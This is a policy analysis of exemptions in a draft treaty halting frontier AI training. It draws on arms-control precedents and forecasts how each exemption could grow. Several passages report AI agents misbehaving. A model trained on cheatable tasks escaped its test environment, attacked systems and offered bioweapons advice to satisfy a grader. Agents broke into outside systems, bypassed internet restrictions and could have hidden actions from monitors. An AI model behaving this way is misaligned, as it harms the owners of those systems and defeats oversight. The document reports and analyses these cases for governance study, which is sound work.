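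"Safety evaluations" is the hardest item to interpret. Evaluating a model usually means testing it, which needs no training. But some safety research does require training, and the resulting model can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The researchers concluded that a lot of cheating during training can make a model willing to take harmful actions to succeed at a task. This finding is useful, but reaching it involved making a model that nobody would want to release. A Director-General would have to decide whether such work counts as a safety evaluation, and whether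 "safe" refers to the purpose of the work or to the resulting model.

The numbers in the clause are also not quite consistent. A post-training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is illegal because it exceeds the post-training limit, but it also falls between 10²² and 10²⁴, the range in which an exemption can bring a presumption of approval. Read literally, the clause could give a company easy permission to retrain an old model heavily for a favoured use. This looks like an oversight in an early draft, and Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revisit the numbers.

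### Research, old models and sensitive sites

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways of training outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. The draft encourages such work in fields including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

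A lawful project can still produce a restricted result. For example, a team working on drug discovery might find a way to train its model with a tenth of the usual data, and the method might work just as well for chatbots. To handle such cases, the draft would require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. American and Chinese auditors could work inside projects that are hard to tell from restricted research. A division of the technical body would define restricted research and could change the definition later.

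The draft's largest permission lets people keep running existing models without applying, provided that any cluster bigger than 16 H100s is in a declared facility where inspectors can check that nobody is using it for banned training. One way to check is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training with current methods needs much faster links than inference does. If the technical body can't verify what a group of chips is doing, their owner has to switch them off, which is a stricter default than any in the older treaties.

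Permission to run old models depends on those models being fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues thought this was reasonable in August 2025, when existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to help create superintelligence faster. They also warned that if developers trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, governments would have to control inference too, which would require much more invasive checks.

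A year later that warning looks more pressing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's new model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Cyberattacks are a different danger from superintelligence, but if a treaty lets everyone keep running existing models, each model that developers finish before the treaty takes effect adds to what it permits.

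Article VII(5) allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security, such as military and intelligence data centres. These sites must still follow the training limits and switch off chips that nobody can verify. But a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it at these sites, because foreign inspectors see the least there.

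### Who can veto what

An Executive Council oversees the technical body. Its initial members, the United States and China, can each veto any of the body's decisions, including exemptions. Other countries that join must obey the limits but get no vote on exemptions, although the council can invite some of them to its discussions.

The same veto could also keep an exemption in place. Suppose both governments accept one for self-driving cars, and three years later the technical body concludes that the exempt models have become too general. Withdrawing the exemption would require another decision by the technical body, which the government with the bigger car industry could veto. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days without asking the council, but the draft doesn't include exemptions in that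 list.

Vetoes can also block inspections. A government that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, but every council member has to agree, so the United States or China could refuse one on its own territory. Both governments would keep using their own intelligence agencies to look for violations, which is some protection.

### What other proposals would leave running

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, has the same FLOP limits and almost the same exemption clause. The main difference is that a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, decides on exemptions. Granting one takes a two-thirds vote, while most other decisions need only a simple majority. If that includes withdrawing an exemption, it would be easier to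 end one than to grant it, and no single government could block either.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a ban on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until somebody can guarantee their safety. The proposal explicitly exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | PauseAI |
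|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban starts at | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, a trillion parameters, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's |
| Smaller runs needing approval | Above 10²² FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP, but 30 days' silence counts as approval | Above a size such as a billion parameters |
| Narrow AI | Needs an exemption above the ban | Needs an exemption above the ban | Outside the ban |
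| Using models | Allowed, with checks on large clusters | Allowed under supervision if far from superintelligence | Needs approval for deployment |
| Who can permit more | Technical body, unless the US or China vetoes | Agency, with two thirds of the council | New international agency |

PauseAI's compute limit is ten times higher than the other two. DeepSeek-R1 used less than half that much compute, so this limit would have allowed it, even though two years of progress in training methods meant the same compute could produce a much more capable model than when GPT-4 came out. The test of expected abilities is meant to catch such models, but it would work only if someone could predict how capable a model would be, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can do.

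The hospital group from the earlier example would find PauseAI's rules much easier to meet, because the ban wouldn't cover its model at any size if the model counted as narrow. But somebody has to decide what counts as narrow, and a developer with a borderline system would press hard for that classification. PauseAI is stricter about using models, though, because an agency would have to approve deployment and could refuse if tests found dangerous capabilities.

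In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a much shorter proposal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The prohibition would let almost all present AI work continue, unless governments also agreed on which of that work leads to superintelligence.

### OpenAI's pause in July and August

The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses are the closest thing to a real test of these ideas, but a weak one. They lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and the companies could end them at any time. Voluntary pauses this short cannot show whether an exemption would gradually widen over the long run. The exemption for inhalers took about 20 years to close. The pauses can show which work a company continues, and what it restarts first, when it writes its own rules.

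In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for succeeding) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

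Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A limited and more secure way of running code came back first. Staff then reviewed the other workloads individually to decide which could restart. They gave priority to safety and alignment work (research on making AI behave as intended) when moving workloads into better-protected environments, but this work still had to meet the new security standards. Article IV(4) would go further by letting safety work exceed a limit that applies to everyone else.

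OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experimental ones, so it wasn't restarting runs in order of size. The company says the large run now had the protections it needed. That may well be right, since a small run with internet access can do more immediate damage than a large one without it. But the larger runs OpenAI had held back were meant to build future versions of Astra, so it also had a commercial reason to restart this one.

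OpenAI made these decisions itself. It slowed work on Astra under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for which abilities require which safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. The company published a fairly detailed account of what it had paused, including an estimate that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the inference it monitored. But outsiders mostly had to trust the company about which runs had stopped and which counted as safety work.

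### Anthropic's pauses

In mid-August Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August the company disclosed that it had already paused some work on unreleased models. The statements are compatible because the pause covered only part of the work, but they show that readers can't tell from the word "pause" alone what has stopped.

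Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during external tests. Someone had wrongly left the test environment connected to the internet. In response, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, internal ones. It also stopped training those models for several weeks in the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. It didn't announce a pause in the less risky environments.

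By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still on hold until a person could review them, and others until the software that monitors for escape attempts was improved.

Safety evaluations are the first activity that Article IV(4) offers to exempt, and they were among the first things Anthropic stopped. The models in these tests ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards because the testers wanted to find out what the models could do. Testers also ran the exercises many thousands of times, which gave the models many chances to do something unexpected. Work done for safety can therefore be some of the riskiest a company does. Without tests nobody would know what the models can do, so this risk isn't a reason to stop testing, but a safety purpose doesn't prove that an activity is safe.

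Anthropic had already tried a different kind of halt in April, when it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults, such as tasks that models could cheat on, and fixed these before using them again. The company admits that the review was imperfect, because staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms and left flawed environments in training longer than they should have.

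No outside body approved any of these restarts. Anthropic planned an independent review of the incidents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour but still finds the most worrying kinds hard to detect before release, which makes it difficult for even a careful company to know when restarting is safe.

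### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

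OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further. It decided never to resume training the model involved. OpenAI announced this hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

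In August OpenAI had let smaller runs continue. This time it stopped runs of every size involving its most capable models, but exempted less capable models. Customers probably noticed little, since OpenAI's statement about the restart, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, refers only to "internal inference", meaning the company's own use of its models.

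Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, which is what the pause was supposed to prevent. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found, and said they hadn't found an easy way out that its monitors would miss. If those agents ran on OpenAI's most capable models, the pause had an exemption for safety testing from the beginning. The exemption was probably necessary, since OpenAI could hardly confirm that its defences worked without attacking them.

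Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed together on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI had set the conditions for restarting and itself decided that it had met them. It announced the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found during a trial review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

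## What do the past cases predict for each kind of AI exemption?

The past cases suggest that most AI exemptions would grow, because companies and governments would keep wanting more exempt work and the draft treaty rarely caps the total. The cases are less useful for predicting whether an exemption would undermine the halt, which depends on what people could build or learn through the exempt work. AI differs from CFCs and plutonium in ways that mostly increase that danger. The greatest risks seem to come from running existing models and from training below the size limit, since both need little or no permission.

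### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

A company that trains a model under an exemption can copy it and use it indefinitely, whereas an inhaler maker uses up its CFCs and has to ask for more the next year. A one-year AI exemption can therefore have permanent results. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) estimates that a leading open model, which anybody can download, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, adds that a government may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. India likewise kept what it learned from its 1974 nuclear explosion after other governments had turned against civil nuclear explosions. Copying makes hollowing out more likely but has little effect on creep.

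AI also changes faster than the older technologies did. An exemption for a tonne of CFCs allowed the same thing a year later, but training methods improve so quickly that if a committee approved a fixed amount of compute, developers could use it to train a much more powerful system a year later.

Demand for AI also differs from demand in the past cases, in a way that makes creep more likely. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Those figures measure different things, and Scher guesses that the AI industry is only about 30 times larger than the CFC industry. But the kind of demand probably matters more than the size. Armies wanted very little nerve agent for defence, whereas almost any business could use a better AI model.

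The small number of leading developers should make exemptions easier to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, and Scher thinks roughly three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. A technical body could know every company that could use a large training exemption, much as chemical weapons inspectors know their Schedule 1 facilities. But the same companies would supply much of the expertise on what is safe, as methyl bromide producers did on the committee that reviewed their product.

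The last difference, that an AI system may be able to do AI research, has no precedent. Barnett worries that a model good enough at this would speed up progress just by running, without any large training run. A permitted activity would then directly cause the progress that the halt is meant to prevent. Such a system could also help end the halt sooner by solving safety problems, but Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable and trustworthy enough to do so.

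Scher points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would endanger even the country that built it, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. Governments that believed this might keep AI exemptions narrower for their own safety. But he also says that people don't yet agree that AI is dangerous the way they agree that nuclear and biological weapons are.

### The case against the analogy

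In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that arms control is a good model for writing AI rules but a poor guide to enforcing them. A warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while AI needs data, algorithms, chips and skilled people, which are spread across the world economy. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," he writes. He notes that a Chinese company was making advanced phone chips within a year of the United States restricting chip exports to China. If he is right, the narrow exemptions of the past are misleading precedents for AI, because they all depended on somebody being able to count or inspect something.

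Still, inspectors can count chips even if they can't inspect ideas. Scher notes that one H100 uses about as much electricity as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a fair-sized town. The Chinese chips are also weaker evidence than Amir suggests. They show that a rival will work around controls imposed on it, but not what it would do under limits it had accepted and could verify the other side was keeping.

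This reply works well for large training runs but badly for running a finished model, which Barnett says may need only a few chips even if training it took 100,000. So Amir's objection is strongest against the exemption for running finished models, which would cover the most activity.

The older cases show how applicants, committees and governments behave when somebody wants more of a banned thing, and there is little reason to expect AI companies to behave very differently. But we can't learn from them what a model will be able to do after three years of exempt work, so forecasts of creep deserve more confidence than forecasts of hollowing out.

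### The forecasts

The forecasts below assume a five-year halt under the terms of Scher and colleagues' draft, starting with the models of late 2026. We count it as creep if the exempt activity at least doubles from its first-year level, or if its permitted purposes or duration grow. We count it as hollowing out if lawful exempt work produces an AI system clearly more generally capable than the best one that existed when the halt began.

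| Exemption | Closest past case | Chance of creep | Chance of hollowing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and evaluation | Biological defence | 80% | 30% |
| Application-specific models | Methyl bromide for farming | 75% | 15% |
| Training below the threshold | 150-kiloton limit on weapon tests | 75% | 45% |
| Running existing models | Feedstock | 90% | 55% |
| Military and intelligence work | Subcritical tests | 70% | 30% |

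These percentages are judgements, and eight cases are too few to distinguish 70 percent from 75 percent. Giving numbers makes the forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Safety research and evaluation

When AI safety researchers train a model to misbehave, as Anthropic's did in the experiment on cheating, their work resembles threat assessment in biodefence. Both are valuable, but outsiders have trouble telling either from banned work.

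How much trouble this causes depends on how much making a model safer differs from making it more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Safetywashing* by giving several dozen language models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and combining the results into one capability score for each model. They then ranked the same models on safety tests and checked how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

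| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Knows how likely it is to be right | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −67% |
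| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for germ weapons | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 68 percent with one another, so the first three tests in the table hardly measured anything separate from general capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mainly tracked general capability.

This shows that more capable models score better on some safety tests, but it doesn't prove that safety research makes models more capable. The correlation still matters for an exemption, because a company allowed to improve its TruthfulQA score could do so by training a more powerful model. Permission to reduce sycophancy would be harder to abuse in this way, since extra capability alone seemed to make sycophancy worse.

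The figures are from 2024 and the models are long out of date, so the exact correlations may no longer hold. Ren and colleagues found that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something other than capability but had become ordinary capability tests. A list of approved safety topics would need updating for the same reason.

Ren and colleagues also write that work is sometimes called safety research because a well-known safety team did it, a company wanted good publicity, or a researcher wanted a grant. For example, scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they can't fully check themselves, but the paper says researchers had increasingly used the term for work that improved mathematics performance. Under a halt, people would have a much stronger incentive to use the safety label than they do when it helps them get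 a grant, because it would bring permission to train models that nobody else could train.

Automating safety research would increase its overlap with general AI development. Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI once had a team working to automate alignment research, and that Anthropic has a team with a similar focus. An AI system that could design safety experiments, write the code and interpret the results would have most of the skills needed to improve AI models in general. An exemption to develop such a system for safety work would come close to permitting what the halt was meant to prevent.

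We are fairly confident that the exemption for safety research would grow. Most people would want this research to continue, the draft sets no overall limit on it, and exceptions to the gain-of-function pause covered nearly half of the halted projects within about three years. This forecast would be wrong if safety work in the fifth year used less than twice as much training compute as in the first year and served the same purposes.

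Developers are less likely than not to use a safety research exemption to build models with greater general capabilities than those from before the halt. The main reasons are that much evaluation involves no training and that either Washington or Beijing could veto a large training run, whereas no outside party could veto biological defence research. Confidence in this forecast is low because one badly judged approval could be enough to allow such a model. The forecast would be wrong if a model trained for safety research beat the best pre-halt model on a wide range of unrelated tasks.

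### Application-specific models

Strawberry growers needed methyl bromide, and they had their government's support and a local reason why each alternative wouldn't work. A hospital group seeking permission to train a medical model would have an even more sympathetic case. Carmakers, drug companies and weather services would then apply too, and an official who had approved one applicant would struggle to justify refusing the next.

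The farm exemption eventually shrank because governments had to specify a quantity each year and because growers found substitutes. The draft treaty has no similar yearly requirement for application-specific models, so their exemption is likely to expand over time.

More efficient training might become something like a substitute, though. For example, the hospital group's model needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. If developers became three times as efficient within a year, the group could train the same model at the limit and would no longer need an exemption. Such gains would gradually remove the smaller requests. But if the halt slowed research on efficiency, these applicants would keep coming back, and many would want a better model by then anyway.

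The exemption is unlikely to hollow out the ban as long as the exempt models stay narrow. A model that only reads scans can't write software or plan experiments, however many hospitals use it. The danger is a general model labeled as medical, which would be like a nuclear explosive placed in a gas well for civilian use. Scher and colleagues observe that more general models have so far taken larger training runs, so officials should be suspicious if an applicant asks for many times the training limit to build a model that does one job.

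This is the most reassuring of the five forecasts and deserves moderate confidence. Testers could check it by giving exempt models tasks from outside their field. It would be wrong if a medical or driving model outperformed the best pre-halt general model at programming or scientific research. The forecast that exemptions will gradually expand would be wrong if the yearly compute used in exempt runs never reached double its first-year total and the list of approved applications didn't grow.

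### Training below a compute threshold

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent for their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The nuclear limit never rose, and the AI limit might not either, because a lasting change would need both the United States and China to agree. More people would probably train small models once they couldn't train large ones, so the number of lawful runs would grow. The bigger problem is that developers get more capability from each FLOP every year, whereas a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy.

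If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP would have achieved at the start. With a threefold yearly improvement, the multiplier after three years is 3³ = 27, so the run matches 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the starting efficiency. With a sixfold yearly improvement, the multiplier over the same period is 216.

The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would need after three years to match what a 10²⁴ FLOP run achieved at the start. It uses the draft's estimate that such a cluster performs 10²² FLOP in about a week.

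| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches after three years | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 27 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 to 4 days |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 18 hours |

With a threefold gain, a lawful run would match DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after 15 months. With a sixfold gain, it would do so after nine months. To keep the limit as strict as it was on the first day, governments would have to lower it after three years to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in the threefold case and about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in the sixfold case. The lower figure is less than half the size of the largest run the draft allows without notifying the authorities.

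#### How fast is efficiency improving?

Nobody knows very precisely how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that it halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about six for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined results from 38 tests, also found faster progress than earlier work had.

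Some estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It forecast about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 percent range of two to 200.

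Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The MIRI figures describe catching up, which means reaching a level someone else has already reached, using less compute. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on a bigger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original's abilities with about 3 percent of the compute. During a halt, nobody could train a much better model to learn from, so distillation should yield less progress as small models approach the best existing ones.

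Other evidence suggests that a compute limit would slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important algorithmic improvements help large runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small run, a decade of new methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35 times a year. Epoch AI calculates an equivalent rate of 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, but warns that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and anything above that is extrapolation.

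*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stop improving if compute stops growing, because developers can't make use of better methods. But it also notes that people facing a permanent limit might get better at using small runs, as university laboratories already do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that progress at the frontier came mainly from more compute, but that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied.

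These findings suggest that developers could use lawful training to recreate today's abilities cheaply but would find it harder to go beyond them. The table's 1.5-fold row is a reasonable guess for a halt that successfully restricted research on training methods. Without those restrictions, threefold seems more likely than 1.5-fold.

Average rates of progress can also mislead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another invention like it could make the limit obsolete before a council could meet.

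#### Starting from an old model

A developer could also start from an existing model. The draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, so someone who started with the best model of 2026 would need only a modest improvement to pass the frontier. This is the most direct way past the halt, but it is also the one researchers have measured least. Epoch AI says there isn't enough public data to estimate how quickly post-training is improving.

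The 45 percent chance of hollowing out combines two cases. The chance might be 20 percent if research restrictions held the efficiency gain to about 1.5 times a year, and 70 percent if they failed and the gain stayed at threefold or more. The technical body would see the approved medium-sized runs, so it could learn fairly early which case applied. It would be strong evidence against this forecast if three years of threefold gains brought no lawful model close to overtaking the pre-halt frontier, or if a lawful model overtook it while gains stayed near 1.5. If the total amount of lawful small-scale training failed to double in five years, that would show that the 75 percent chance of creep was too high.

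### Running existing models

The Montreal Protocol's feedstock exemption is the closest match here, because the draft treaty also lets companies and their customers decide the quantity. Demand would probably rise further during a halt, because people who couldn't get a better model would find more uses for the ones they had.

The one possible limit in the draft is that its Executive Council may restrict how many AI chips factories make each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth, which would indirectly cap total computing. But the United States and China would both have to agree to this, at a cost to their own companies. Barnett also lists society's growing dependence on AI among the changes that would be difficult to reverse. Creep is therefore the forecast that deserves the most confidence, and only a chip limit that kept total use from doubling within five years would be likely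 to prove it wrong.

More use doesn't necessarily lead to more capability. A million people asking an old model for recipes brings nobody closer to superintelligence, but two kinds of use could. First, developers can let a model work longer on each problem, which often improves its answers, and connect it to better tools. Better tools can matter a great deal even when the rule doesn't change, as they did for subcritical tests. Second, developers can use the model for AI research.

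The main uncertainty is how far AI researchers could get under a training limit. An idea for a better training method has little value until somebody tests it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. If that remains true, a thousand automated researchers would soon have more ideas than they could lawfully test. Epoch AI's newsletter article calls this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and says that automated researchers might find ways around the shortage of compute.

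Because the forecast starts with models more than a year newer than those Scher and colleagues were willing to leave running, it puts the chance of hollowing out slightly above half, though with low confidence. A reader who thinks compute will remain the bottleneck should put it well below half. One test would be to give the same models the same research and programming tasks each year, with the best tools available at the time. If scores had barely improved after three years, and AI research had produced no faster gains in efficiency, the forecast would look wrong.

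If it turned out to be right, the mistake would be very hard to correct. Barnett expects that governments would then have to monitor even small clusters that could run a dangerous model, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Under the feedstock rule, inspectors could at least still find the factories.

### Military and intelligence work

Governments that want the results run subcritical tests at closed weapons sites. The tests come close to what is banned, and outsiders can't reliably check whether they cross the limit. Military data centres would be in a similar position, since the draft treaty would let foreign inspectors see less of them.

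Scher and colleagues included this concession partly because many military and intelligence computers are unrelated to AI, and their owners may not want any monitoring at all. They admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair. The concession would also give officials a reason to classify more sites as sensitive. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before a halt to keep some outside the system, and might keep inspectors away from secret research programmes even if nothing forbidden was happening there. An honest government would then have no convincing way to prove its honesty, a problem biodefence laboratories have had for 50 years.

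The share of larger chip clusters at sensitive sites is therefore likely to grow (moderate confidence). The technical body could measure this share because every country would have to send it an updated register of its larger clusters at least every 90 days. The forecast would be wrong if the share held steady for five years, or if both governments gave inspectors the same access to military sites as to commercial ones.

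The 30 percent chance of hollowing out covers only lawful work, such as using existing models to plan operations or find security flaws. A secret training run above the limit would be a violation, and we can't estimate how likely that is from the past cases. They do show that such a run could stay hidden for a long time, as the Soviet germ programme did until scientists defected.

Barnett is somewhat reassured that few people can do leading AI research, since their rivals might notice if many of them disappeared into a government programme. This is a good point for now, but it depends on people doing the work. A programme that used AI systems for most of its research would need to recruit far fewer scientists, so fewer people could defect. For the same reason, confidence in the 30 percent estimate is very low. Evidence that a military laboratory had lawfully produced a system well beyond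 the pre-halt frontier would refute the forecast, but other governments might never see it.

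## Could an AI exemption be written to stay narrow, or is none better?

AI exemptions would probably grow because the draft treaty mostly doesn't cap their total, set end dates or require proof of need. Negotiators could add those rules, refuse all exemptions, or wait and raise the training limit for everyone. Adding the rules looks like the best option for narrow systems, such as AI that reads medical scans, but it would do little about the riskier things the draft already allows.

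### The argument that exemptions make bans possible

Governments sign agreements without knowing what voters and industries will demand of them later. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, used a mathematical model to study how trade agreements can handle this uncertainty with escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend a promise without breaking the agreement.

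In the model, two governments decide each year whether to keep their trade barriers low. Both do well in the long run if they cooperate, but each would gain that year by protecting its own firms while the other keeps its barriers low. That gain varies unpredictably, because a price shock or an election can strengthen the firms that want protection.

Without an escape clause, a government cooperates only because cheating would end the agreement. Pressure to protect its firms may eventually get so strong that it cheats anyway. An escape clause lets it protect them if it makes a set concession, such as lowering another tariff, and then return to the agreement the next year. The other government tolerates this because it may want to do the same one day.

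How much a government must give up to use an exemption matters a great deal. In a simplified example with invented numbers, staying in the agreement is worth 10 to a government, and protecting its firms gains it 2 in an ordinary year, 6 in a bad year and 15 in a crisis.

| Price of escape | Ordinary year | Bad year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 4 | Complies | Escapes, then returns | Escapes, then returns |
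| 12 | Complies | Complies | Leaves for good |

At a price of 1, the agreement hardly restrains anyone. At a price of 12, it works until the first crisis, when the government would get 15 − 12 + 10 = 13 by paying and 15 by walking out, so it leaves. At a price of 4, paying gives it 15 − 4 + 10 = 21, so it stays.

Trade history supports the idea that governments use an exemption less when using it carries a penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that used the formal escape clause had to compensate foreign exporters or face retaliation. It could avoid this by imposing antidumping duties, which target foreign goods sold at unfairly low prices. Bown (2002) reports that from 1987 to 1994 governments used the escape clause 18 times and imposed more than 700 antidumping measures. The evidence that escape clauses make agreements last longer is weaker, because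 Rosendorff and Milner give examples but leave a proper test to later research.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos similarly argues that governments don't have to fight as hard over a treaty's first terms if it ends or comes up for renegotiation after a fixed time, because a bad bargain won't last forever. Rosendorff and Milner think renegotiating a whole agreement is more burdensome than using an escape clause and less likely to succeed. Koremenos and Nau also collected the notice periods for withdrawal in 86 agreements. Finke calculates that four months would be at the 28th percentile, so most of these agreements require at least that much notice.

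Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties often have no temporary escape clause, and suggest that this is because the public and interest groups are less involved. A treaty halting AI would have the stakes of an arms treaty, but it would face strong domestic lobbying, as trade deals do, because hospitals, carmakers and investors would all want more computing power.

A government can lower a tariff again after a bad year, while a country that suspends an AI limit for a year can keep the model it trained. That is a strong reason not to copy GATT's escape clause. The argument that exemptions help persuade governments to sign is stronger. Many countries would not have joined GATT without safeguards, and some might refuse an AI halt that stopped hospitals from training better models for reading medical scans. This supports exempting work that is tolerable during the halt, but not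 letting a government suspend the halt whenever it is under pressure.

### The argument for allowing none

If a treaty has no exemptions, inspectors who find an oversized training run don't have to ask what it is for. Scher and colleagues want some of this simplicity, so their draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and nobody has to prove intent. They also point out that numerical caps prevent disputes over wording. An exemption for "medical technology" would bring those disputes back.

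Refusing everyone is also easier to defend than approving a hospital and then turning down a carmaker. But trade law suggests that governments can list permitted purposes without creating a loophole, by making the exceptions very hard to use. GATT and its counterpart for services have general exceptions for aims such as protecting health, and a government must pass three tests in a row to use one. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, found that 46 of 48 attempts to use these exceptions in trade disputes failed. That count leaves out policies that nobody challenged, so it probably makes the exceptions look harder to use than they are.

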